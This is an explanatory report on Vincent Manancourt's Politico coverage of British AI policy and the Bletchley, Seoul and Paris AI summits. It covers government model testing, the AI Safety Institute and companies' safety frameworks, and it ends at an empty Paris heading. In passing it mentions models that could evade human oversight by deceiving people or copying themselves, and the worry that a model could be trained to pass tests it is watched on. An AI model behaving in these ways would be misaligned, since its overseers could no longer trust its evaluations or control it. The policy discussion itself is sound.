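# Vincent Manancourt's reporting and the AI summits in Seoul and Paris

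## Who is Vincent Manancourt, and which AI summits did he cover?

Vincent Manancourt is a former technology reporter for Politico, which covers politics and policy. From February 2023 to December 2024 he covered British technology policy from London. During that time the British government set out to lead international work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) and began a series of summits at which governments and AI companies discussed the risks of the most advanced systems. The first was held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the second in Seoul in May 2024 and the third in Paris in February 2025. Manancourt held this job during the first two summits but left Politico before the third.

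### From Brussels to London

Manancourt covered data protection before AI. He had been deputy editor of Global Data Review, a specialist publication on data law, before Politico hired him for its Brussels technology team. Ahmed (2019), in *Manancourt joins Politico tech team*, reported the move in December 2019 and gave Manancourt's subject as data protection. He wrote often about the GDPR, the EU's data privacy law, and how well regulators enforced it.

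Manancourt's London job began in February 2023. Roush (2023), in *Manancourt to lead UK tech coverage for Politico*, described him as the leader of an expanded British operation. According to Tobitt (2023), in *Politico launches new Pro subscription product on UK tech policy*, Oscar Williams, formerly of the New Statesman, ran the team as editor, with Tom Bristow as technology reporter and Manancourt as senior technology reporter. So Manancourt led the coverage as its most senior reporter, with Williams as his editor.

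Roush (2024) reported in *Tech reporter Manancourt joins policy and comms firm* on 12 December 2024 that Manancourt had joined Milltown Partners, which advises clients on policy and communications. Roush also wrote that Manancourt's 2021 investigation of data security failures at Amazon contributed to a record €746 million fine.

The Paris summit took place on 10–11 February 2025 (Scott, *What you need to know about France's AI Action Summit*), two months after Manancourt left. He can have covered the approach to Paris at most, and other reporters wrote Politico's dispatches from the summit. He was one of six reporters on *Inside global battle for AI* (Scott, Volpicelli and colleagues, 2024), which recounts the diplomacy before the Bletchley summit. For Seoul, his employment dates show only that he held the job at the time.

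### What Bletchley was for

The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) says Britain called the summit to identify next steps for the safe development of "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, such as writing, programming and answering scientific questions, while older systems did one. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in November 2023, but newer models have long since surpassed it.

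The timing of the Bletchley summit owed a lot to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. In *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, a report from Bletchley for Time, Perrigo (2023) described how the chatbot's popularity revived the once marginal idea that AI might one day threaten humanity's existence, and pushed governments to consider whether to regulate AI. Other international bodies, including the G7, the OECD and the United Nations, were already working on AI. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, an analysis from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, argues that Bletchley stood out because it took seriously the possibility that the leading companies would achieve their stated aim of building artificial general intelligence.

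About 150 people attended, from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups. They included Elon Musk, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, and Kamala Harris, then US vice president. China sent representatives, which mattered to the hosts because a discussion of worldwide risks would have looked inadequate without the second AI power. Some attendees were unhappy with the guest list. Vidushi Marda, a Bangalore-based delegate from the non-profit REAL ML, asked Perrigo why most of the campaign groups present came from the US and the UK. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group, complained of "complete industry capture" of the conversation.

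The participating governments issued the Bletchley Declaration on the first day. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the EU, including China, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States. New Zealand joined in October 2024. The signatories acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or not, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also said that developers of unusually powerful systems have a particularly strong responsibility for safety.

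Then they agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to each develop their own policies in response, "recognising our approaches may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". That flexibility explains how so many governments with such different systems could sign. The Declaration does not commit any country to a particular law, and Perrigo reported that officials at Bletchley did not even try to agree on enforceable limits. The scientific work had a more definite result, as the countries backed a report on the state of the evidence. It was to be led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

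### What governments and companies agreed on testing

On the second day, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the promise that Britain advertised most, that AI companies would let governments test their models before release. This is usually called pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders, here a government body, examine a model while its developer can still change it or hold it back. Until then, only the companies had tested new models for safety, and Sunak said in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023) that nobody should rely on them to "mark their own homework".

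*Safety Testing* (2023), the UK government's chair's statement behind the announcement, is much more careful than the announcement itself. It covers a smaller group than the Declaration: ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US), the EU, and ten companies. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China and 17 other countries signed the Declaration but were not part of the statement.

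The participants acknowledged that the risks of new frontier models need rigorous assessment before and after deployment. Developers were to devise and carry out safety tests. Governments recognised "their increasing role" in seeing that outsiders also evaluate the models that companies build on their territory, but they could do very little and still comply with the terms. They planned to invest in public testing capacity "depending on their circumstances", and to share results with the other countries where a model would be in use, but only where they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". They would also work towards shared testing standards "in due course".

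The companies put their names to a statement that recognised the importance of collaborating with governments on testing, but none of them undertook in it to hand over a model. In the chair's summary of the same day, the UK government recorded that companies had agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models. Earlier in the summary, it described a stronger agreement, to "state-led testing of the next generation of models before they are released". Sunak called it a "historic agreement" in the press release. The British government therefore gave several versions of the Bletchley promise, all dated 2 November 2023, and whether a company later broke its word depends a good deal on which version is used.

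Perrigo noticed the lack of detail at once. Sunak had already announced in June 2023 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models, and he did not explain how the new agreement differed from that, if it did. He also did not make clear what kind of access he meant. A developer can let testers send a model questions through an interface (an API) and study the replies, or it can give them the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Testers who have the weights can run the model on their own machines, alter it and look inside it. Companies guard the weights closely because anyone who copies them has in effect copied the model.

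The statement has other gaps. It sets no time period for testing before release, so a week would satisfy it as well as three months. It names broad areas of concern, such as national security and harm to society, but specifies no tests. It also has no provision for the most important case, where the testers find something dangerous and the company wants to release the model anyway.

The statement gives each government a role in testing models developed in its own country. Eight of the ten companies are based in the United States, so Britain depended on American goodwill to examine most of the models it hoped to test. Another clause preserves governments' right to protect their citizens from models that companies deploy on their territory, but it doesn't give them a right of access to those models.

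The participants did discuss stronger measures, and the chair's summary lists several ideas for later meetings: writing the voluntary promises into law, requiring developers to prove a model safe before deploying it, and letting governments test models during training. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said in the press release that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability". Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture and was among the more alarmed people present, was less critical. He told Perrigo that such a summit is where "the groundwork gets laid", and that policy gets made elsewhere.

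### The AI Safety Institute

Britain used the summit to launch the AI Safety Institute to do the testing. The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a temporary team that the government had set up earlier in 2023. Its mission, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Institute* overview, was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. Its three functions were evaluating advanced models before and after deployment, doing basic safety research, and passing information between governments, companies and academics. Its first milestone was to have an evaluation process ready for the models due in 2024.

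The AI Safety Institute could ask a company for a model, test it if the company agreed, and report what it found. It was not a regulator, so it could not block a model the way a medicines regulator can refuse to license a drug. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* (2024) notes that none of the safety institutes governments had founded by then were regulators.

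The institute still exists, now as the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed. Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. It has continued to test frontier models, and in 2026 it published an evaluation of the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

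### Why Seoul and Paris followed

The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration looked forward to meeting again in 2024, and by the end of the summit South Korea and France had volunteered to host the next two. South Korea would co-host a "mini virtual summit" within six months, and France would hold the next full summit in person after a year. The Seoul summit took place a few weeks late, and the Paris summit about three months late.

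There were practical reasons to hold a series of summits. Participants expected much more powerful models within the year, so any conclusions from November 2023 would soon be out of date. Bengio needed an audience of governments for his report. The harder proposals, on legal force and proof of safety, had been left for later hosts. Brookings called the effort the "Bletchley Park process" and described its goal as largely voluntary agreement on how to assess AI risk and how to check what companies do about it.

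The Seoul summit took place on 21–22 May 2024. A week earlier, techUK (2024), the British technology trade association, had brought more than 50 business representatives together with the technology secretary to discuss their hopes for it. Most countries sent ministers to Seoul, whereas leaders had gone to Bletchley. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary promises on managing severe risks. The Paris summit ended with a declaration that the US and the UK did not sign. India hosted the summit in 2026, and Switzerland will host it in 2027, according to *Switzerland to Host 2027 World AI Summit in Geneva* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency ANI.

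### What a policy newsletter is

Much of Manancourt's work in these years went into Morning Technology UK, a daily newsletter from Politico Pro, a subscription service for people who follow policy for a living. Tobitt reported that Pro's British technology edition would start on 27 February 2023 with a morning newsletter, news alerts and articles. Politico sold Pro to organisations partly on the promise that subscribers would see exclusive material before the public did. In *Tech Reporter*, an advertisement for a reporter on the London team, Politico described the audience as sophisticated insiders. The team's reporters also wrote for Politico's free websites.

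Members of Parliament and their staff are among the readers. w4mp's *POLITICO PRO UK*, a notice on a website for people who work for MPs, offers them the newsletters at no additional cost. Job advertisements in the newsletter suggest who else reads it. The 6 February 2024 issue lists openings for a public policy manager at the cybersecurity firm Darktrace, a government affairs manager at Vodafone and a technology specialist at the lobbying and communications firm Hill & Knowlton.

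That issue, *Rishi bides his time on AI* (Manancourt, Bristow and Clarke, 2024), also shows how a newsletter differs from a news article. An article usually covers one event for readers who know nothing about it, identifies its sources as far as possible and leaves out the reporter's opinions. The newsletter takes ten minutes to read and has short items on the day's main story, the parliamentary timetable, news from abroad, and appointments and departures. It leaves many names and abbreviations unexplained because subscribers already know them. The lead item is part report and part preview because it concerns a government paper on AI regulation due out later that day.

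The tone is also different. Manancourt and his colleagues joke that the government's caution does not "exactly scream decisiveness", then argue a few paragraphs later that waiting might not be such a bad approach. They also say they have "heard whispers" that a ministerial review of children's use of social media was not going ahead, but don't indicate where they heard this. Insiders can weigh such a hint against what they hear from their own contacts, but later readers should treat it as a lead to check against official documents and subsequent events. Manancourt is credited first on this issue, followed by Bristow and Laurie Clarke, but nothing in it shows which of the three wrote a given item.

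## What did Manancourt report about British AI policy between the summits?

The fullest example of Manancourt's reporting between the Bletchley and Seoul summits is the Morning Technology UK newsletter of 6 February 2024. Its lead item covered whether Britain would back the companies' voluntary promises with law, a question Bletchley had left open.

In March 2023 the government had published a white paper, a document that sets out policy before any legislation. It gave existing regulators five principles to apply to AI in their own fields and proposed no new AI law. The newsletter previewed the government's forthcoming response to the 12-week public consultation that followed.

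### No trigger for a law

Manancourt and colleagues reported that ministers had "inched closer" to hard rules, or at least to "targeted binding measures" on the most advanced general-purpose AI. They also reported that the government had listed questions it wanted to answer first, but had not set any tests or thresholds that would trigger legislation. In their judgement, "we're pretty much where we were 10 months ago."

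The UK government's response, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), largely supports the factual claims. Ministers expected every country to eventually want mandatory rules for the developers of the most capable systems, and promised to legislate "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do". Before legislating, the government would have to conclude that existing safeguards were no longer adequate, that it could not count on all the companies to carry out their voluntary measures, and that existing legal powers would not be enough. It would also have to be confident that new rules would reduce risk significantly without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

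These are tests of a kind, so the newsletter slightly overstated the point. But each condition depends on how confident ministers feel, and nobody outside government could point to an event that showed the time for a law had come. The EU's AI Act has a more concrete threshold. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, explains that the Act initially singled out models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, or calculations. The British government suggested that its own thresholds might combine computing power with capability test results, and then listed how to design such a threshold among its open questions.

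The verdict that little had changed is more debatable. Ritchie and colleagues think the response went further than the government had gone before, because the 2023 white paper had called it premature to act on general-purpose models. Computer Weekly, like Manancourt, emphasised continuity, reporting that the government had "doubled down" on leaving AI to existing regulators. The government had changed its mind about whether Britain would eventually need a law, but hardly at all about what to do in 2024, so the newsletter gave subscribers the correct impression that rules were not coming soon.

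### The argument over waiting

Manancourt and colleagues quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI. Birtwistle saw a real risk that further delay would leave Britain "powerless" to prevent harm from AI. He said a law would take a year or longer to pass, about as long as ChatGPT had taken to go from a niche research area to mass use.

The newsletter's writers then answered him under the label "But but but". They argued that waiting "might not be the worst approach at this stage", because the EU now had to implement a law that was the first of its kind. They doubted that the EU enforced its existing laws well, citing the GDPR, Manancourt's old subject in Brussels. Britain could watch how the EU fared before writing its own rules. They gave no source for this argument, so it should be read as comment.

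The Ada Lovelace Institute (2024) published Birtwistle's full statement the next day. It is more favourable to ministers than the quotation in the newsletter. He credited the government with strengthening its approach and called the AI Safety Institute a promising first step. But he complained that the policy was "all eyes, no hands", because Britain had built up the means to see risks coming without the powers to prevent them, and relied on the goodwill of companies such as Microsoft, Google and Meta.

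Birtwistle was concerned about delay, since a government that waits for clear proof that it needs a law will get one at least a year after the proof arrives. The newsletter warned that a law written early may be a bad one. Both can be right, and the choice between acting early and waiting depends on how well the voluntary system works in the meantime. The government also had doubts about that, writing in its response that intense competition to release more capable systems called for vigilance and that commercial incentives might not always match the public good.

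The wait has lasted much longer than the year Birtwistle had in mind. Labour won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", but Ritchie and colleagues found a year later that the government had not delivered it. They suggest that ministers may have feared losing investment, particularly from the United States. If so, the delay had little to do with learning from Europe's mistakes, the reason given in the newsletter.

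### Money for regulators

British policy relied on existing regulators, so they needed to understand AI. Manancourt and colleagues reported that the government would set up a £10 million fund to help them prepare, but that as many as 90 regulators would have to bid for it and it might look like "pocket money" by the time it reached them. Split equally among 90, the fund would give each about £111,000, roughly enough to employ one or two specialists for a year.

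The government's response confirms the £10 million. Birtwistle also thought the sum far too small, and compared it with the hundreds of millions of pounds a year that Britain spends on safety in other critical industries. The newsletter's figure of nearly £90 million for research also matches the response, in which the government announced £80 million for nine research hubs and £9 million for a partnership with the US on responsible AI.

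The writers reported that regulators had until 30 April 2024 to publish their plans for AI. These plans were to inform an analysis of gaps in the existing rules, a step that could have led to firmer ones. Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the Commons science and technology committee, welcomed the analysis, although he had criticised the government for being slow.

### The institute's first tests and two departures

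The same issue carried two short items on the AI Safety Institute, both based on a progress report that the institute had published the day before. In the first, the institute said it had started pre-deployment testing of advanced systems, three months after governments and companies had endorsed such testing at Bletchley. Manancourt and colleagues attributed the claim to the institute and did not vouch for it, which was sensible because Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, had not named any company or model in the report. Hogarth did say that the tests covered AI systems' potential to help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, their effects on society, their ability to act on their own, and the strength of developers' safeguards.

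The second item was about staff. The newsletter's summary said the institute was losing "two of its most high-profile hires". David Krueger was returning to academia and advocacy, and Rumman Chowdhury, whom the institute had named as a research director only in October, was leaving partly to concentrate on other projects. This matches Hogarth's report, except that Hogarth said Krueger had stayed six months and the newsletter said both had stayed less than that.

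The summary gave the two departures more prominence than Hogarth did. He had led with two arrivals, Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Chris Summerfield from Oxford, whom the newsletter mentioned further down. By Hogarth's count, the team's combined experience with frontier AI had still grown, from 150 years in November to 168 in January. Two early departures were newsworthy at an organisation with 23 technical researchers, but they did not mean it was shrinking.

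### Two longer pieces

Manancourt also worked on two longer pieces in 2024. Their headlines and summaries describe their subjects but are not enough to judge the strength of their evidence. *Inside global battle for AI*, published in March, was the joint investigation into the contest over who would write the rules for the technology, so its findings can't be credited to Manancourt alone. In December, the month his move to Milltown Partners became public, he published a feature on the AI Safety Institute.

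### What access the institute had

TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), published a month after Manancourt's feature, is the best independent account of the institute's early work. It explains what "testing" involved, which the one-line item of February 2024 left out.

The government had first asked the companies for their models' weights. The companies refused to consider it, because giving the weights to one government would make it harder to refuse others, and they had spent millions of dollars protecting the weights from theft. Officials soon realised they could do the tests they had in mind through a chat interface. They dropped the request and privately admitted it had been a mistake.

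Testing through an interface raised another problem. The models stayed on the companies' own computers, so a company that could watch the tests might train its model to pass them without removing the dangerous behaviour. The two sides agreed that the companies would keep no logs of the institute's tests and would not ask individual testers to identify themselves. In return, the testers would not type classified information into the models, and they used stand-ins instead. Irving explained that a tester can ask about a harmless virus, because a model that gives expert help with it could do the same for a dangerous one.

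Ilott and Leung, the institute's director and chief technology officer, wrote in *Our First Year* that it had evaluated 16 models by November 2024. They described three methods. The institute used automated tests with hundreds of questions to gauge a model's abilities quickly. Specialists in a particular threat probed the model in realistic scenarios. The institute also ran studies, similar to medical trials, to measure whether people such as novices or computer science students got better at potentially harmful tasks with AI's help.

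Of the 16 models, TIME could identify only three that the institute had tested before launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. There may have been more, since the institute often keeps its results private. Still, the number of models tested is a poor measure of how often companies gave early access. Ilott and Leung wrote that the institute never endorses a model's safety, so a test did not amount to approval. Irving told TIME that the science was too weak to rule out all risks.

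### Powers and standing in 2026

In its February 2024 response, the UK government said that if the institute found a dangerous capability, it would discuss safeguards with the developer and work with the government's existing bodies for managing risk. But the institute had no power to order a change or stop a release, and Irving acknowledged that this affected its behaviour. "We want to preserve our relationships with labs," he told TIME, and he thought this was hard to avoid in a purely voluntary system.

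The voluntary system has achieved more than Birtwistle's word "powerless" suggests. According to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, the institute has evaluated more than 30 frontier models. It found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and all were fixed before OpenAI released the model in 2025. In 2026 Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous for general release, and the institute was the only non-American body to get early access. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) calls the institute the anchor of Britain's leading role in international discussions of AI governance, and cites the early access as a sign of how much Anthropic trusted it.

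The institute's dependence on goodwill became a serious problem in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the British testers until US agencies had reviewed them. Politico broke the story, long after Manancourt had left. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report, says the US wanted to make sure that its systems were secure before partners received the models. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

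The Trump administration then changed its mind. The Telegraph revealed the reversal on 11 October, and The Straits Times relayed the news in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) put the interruption at 17 days in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. They rate the institute's work highly but conclude that it can no longer take early access for granted.

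Birtwistle had warned in 2024 against waiting until companies stopped cooperating. A foreign government, rather than the companies, later interrupted the cooperation, and neither he nor the newsletter had raised that possibility. The interruption was short, but it weakens the case for waiting, which assumed that Britain could keep examining new models while it decided what to do.

The institute's legal position has barely changed. Ilott and Leung wrote in 2024 that the government planned to put it on a statutory footing, meaning that an Act of Parliament would define its role. Now called the AI Security Institute, it still describes itself as a directorate of a government department. In November 2026 the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that Britain had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the committee's report,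 lists ten gaps, starting with the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The list also includes the lack of any legal right of access to models and of any power to halt a release.

Ministers have begun to seek some of these powers. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an article for the opinion site UnHerd, Smith (2026) reports that the government tabled a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in October 2026. According to Smith, the clause would give very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Such a law would make the institute less reliant on goodwill, but an American company that received another request like September's would still have to choose between the British and American governments.

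## What did the Seoul summit agree, and did the companies keep their promises?

The promises Britain collected from AI companies at the Seoul summit depended on the companies' goodwill, as did its testing of their models. On 21 and 22 May 2024 governments issued three texts, and sixteen AI companies signed a fourth, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Only the companies accepted a firm deadline. Each promised to publish a safety framework, explaining how it measures and limits severe risks, before the Paris summit in February 2025. By December 2025 there were twenty signatories, and twelve had published a framework. No report on the Seoul summit under Manancourt's byline has been found.

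### What the governments signed

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, and Rishi Sunak chaired an online meeting of leaders on the first day, and ministers met in person in Seoul on the second. The leaders of the EU and the same ten countries that had joined the Bletchley statement on testing, among them the UK, the US, France and Japan, issued the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024). In it they call safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals", a broader agenda than Bletchley's. They only "note" the companies' commitments, so no government undertook to check whether the companies kept them.

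The same governments also attached the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). In it, they said they might share information about models' capabilities and risks, build tests together and monitor AI incidents, and that they hoped to form an international network. According to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, this cooperation was one of the summit's main gains, because Japan, South Korea and Canada had now announced their own safety institutes. The network still exists, but its name no longer includes "safety". *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists it as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

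On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a statement on severe risks. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists among the signatories all ten countries from the day before, as well as India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The ministers named two abilities that could make a model severely dangerous: giving meaningful help to non-state groups that want chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also planned to identify shared risk thresholds, with "the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. That wording was not binding, and in November 2026 a Commons committee still counted undefined risk thresholds among the gaps in British law.

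China had signed the Bletchley Declaration but none of the governments' texts in Seoul. The hosts had invited it only to the ministers' meeting, as at Bletchley, so the leaders' declaration was never really open to it. It attended that meeting, and The Independent reported that it took part in the talks without signing the ministers' statement. It later signed the Paris statement, as Ritchie and colleagues point out. One Chinese company, Zhipu AI, was among the sixteen that signed the companies' commitments.

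### What the companies promised

The other fifteen were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and xAI. Four more companies joined later: 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia. The UK government last added names to the official list in its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

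AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, holds the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). A company begins by assessing a model's risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It should consider what the model can do, how people will use or misuse it, and how well the safeguards work. It should also consider tests by outsiders, including its home government, but only as appropriate.

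The company then sets risk thresholds, the levels at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable unless reduced. It has to explain how it chose them, give examples of intolerable situations, and monitor how close its models are to breaching them. It should take advice from "trusted actors" such as its home government. The signatories agreed that it should be possible to tell whether a model has breached a threshold, but they did not agree on who would decide.

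A company must have a procedure ready in case a model breaches a threshold. It may then continue developing or deploying the model only if it assesses that safeguards would bring the remaining risk back below the threshold. If no safeguards can do that, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This was the strongest promise any company made at the first two summits.

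Each company was to include all of this in a safety framework published before the Paris summit. The companies also promised to report publicly on how they carried out the commitments, but could leave out details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. They had to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in checking them. They could change their approach later if they publicly explained why.

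### One model at a threshold

Anthropic's launch of its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025 is an example of the process. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes it briefly. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets thresholds for a model's ability to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and for its ability to do AI research on its own. A model that reaches one of these thresholds needs stronger protection.

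Anthropic released Opus 4 with a set of protections called ASL-3 as a precaution, because it had not been able to clearly rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold. It guarded the model's weights more closely and made the model more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to ignore its safety rules.

Anthropic itself decided which dangers to include and where to set the thresholds, interpreted the evidence about Opus 4, chose the safeguards, judged them good enough, and approved the release. The Seoul text calls for outside advice on thresholds and mentions outside tests, but gives no outsider a veto. Anthropic read the evidence cautiously. A less careful company could have looked at the same uncertain results, concluded that its model was below the threshold, released it without extra protection, and still said that it had kept its Seoul promises.

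### Who published a framework

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they came to Seoul, so they had little left to do to keep the promise to publish. The other companies had almost nine months. When the deadline came, nobody at the Paris summit held them to account. According to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, the summit's programme left out any follow-up on the promise.

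The November 2025 update to Yoshua Bengio's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced frameworks. Over half had done so in 2025, either in the last weeks before the deadline or after it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also counted 12 in December 2025. METR is a non-profit that tests AI models, and it helped Anthropic develop the first such framework in 2023. The table follows METR's list of companies, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

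| | Signed in Seoul | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | |
| Published no framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM summarised its existing practices without addressing severe risks, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices. Zhang and colleagues count both as failures, so they conclude that eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, broke the promise.

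The record had hardly improved by mid-2026. The twice-yearly *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. It covers nine companies, seven of them Seoul signatories. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework almost sixteen months after the deadline. The index does not cover the other thirteen signatories, and some of them may have published frameworks since December.

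### What the frameworks contain

A published safety framework can contain very few real commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came top with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. These standards are harsh for a young field, but a company that copied the best practice of each of its competitors would have scored 54%, so a lack of know-how doesn't fully explain the low marks. The study also found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them.

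The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that xAI had no procedure connecting a breached threshold to the decision to release a model, although the Seoul text calls for one. They also found that OpenAI's leaders could overrule the company's safety advisory group. The institute could not verify the companies' claims, so its finding that Anthropic and Meta had put most of their frameworks into practice depends on what the companies reported.

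Companies have also weakened the promise to stop. Zhang and colleagues report that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Anthropic cited a collective action problem, because a company that pauses alone puts itself at a disadvantage while its competitors carry on and the danger remains. METR's policy director feared a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk rises gradually with no fixed threshold at which anyone has to react. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own.

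It is arguable whether this breaks the Seoul commitments. They allow companies to change their approach if they explain why, and Anthropic did explain. But the companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above the threshold, with no exception for what competitors do, so a promise to stop only if others stop too is weaker than the one made in Seoul.

### Laws that now require frameworks

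Some governments have since made safety frameworks compulsory. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. They must describe how they test for dangerous capabilities and what precautions they take when a model passes a threshold. They must also report any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury within 24 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million, according to Zhang and colleagues. New York's RAISE Act, which has nearly identical text, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI, SB 315.

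The EU's AI Act, by contrast, places binding duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Those who sign the code must write a framework before they put a model on the European market. They must define levels of risk by what a model can measurably do, including at least one level that no current model has reached, and estimate when their models might pass the highest. Mistral has signed the code, although it did not publish the framework it promised in Seoul. Meta, which did publish one, refused to sign.

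California can now fine a developer that publishes nothing, while at the Paris summit nobody even questioned such developers. But developers in California still set their own thresholds, so they still do much of the judging themselves, as in the Opus 4 example. Britain, which co-hosted the Seoul summit where the companies made their commitments, has no such law, after a long delay that Manancourt and his colleagues began describing in February 2024.

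### The argument over voluntary promises

Holden Karnofsky, who has written widely on AI risk, made the best-known case for promises of this kind, which he called "if-then commitments". Under such a commitment, if a model gains a certain dangerous ability, the company must have certain safeguards in place. Karnofsky argued that people who disagree about how soon such abilities will arrive can still agree on how to respond when they do. He also thought voluntary frameworks could serve as prototypes for regulation.

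The second prediction has come true, since the frameworks informed the rules in California, New York and the EU. This is the best evidence that the Seoul commitments were worth having. Bengio had wanted this from the start. When he welcomed the commitments in May 2024, he said in a statement quoted by Tech Monitor that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them. Critics can reply that laws based on the companies' frameworks repeat their vagueness, and that this process let the companies shape their own regulation.

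Supporters also point out that the promises reached many countries. The UK government advertised the agreement as a "historic first" because it included companies from North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East. No single country's law could have covered them all. The wider reach has produced little in China, where none of the three signatories has published a framework. They are still subject to Chinese rules, which since 2023 have required security assessments before many public AI services are released. Zhang and colleagues note that those rules mostly concern content and security, and were not written to address catastrophes.

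The main objection to voluntary promises is that pausing a leading model is very expensive, so a company has good reason to comply on paper and avoid ever concluding that it must stop. Companies' record on earlier promises gives this objection some support. The November 2025 update to Bengio's report cites a study that found companies did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on securing their models' weights. Outsiders can check for a watermark much more easily than they can inspect a company's security. Researchers have proposed independent reviews of whether companies follow their frameworks, which would help, but the Seoul text does not require them.

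Companies sometimes hold back a model without a legal order, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it judged Claude Mythos too dangerous for general release. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with added safeguards, in June, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it on national security grounds. The Seoul commitments have no way to settle a dispute between a company and its home government over whether a model is safe enough to release, and the department used its export-control powers instead.

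## Why did the Paris summit turn away from safety, and why did the US and UK not sign?

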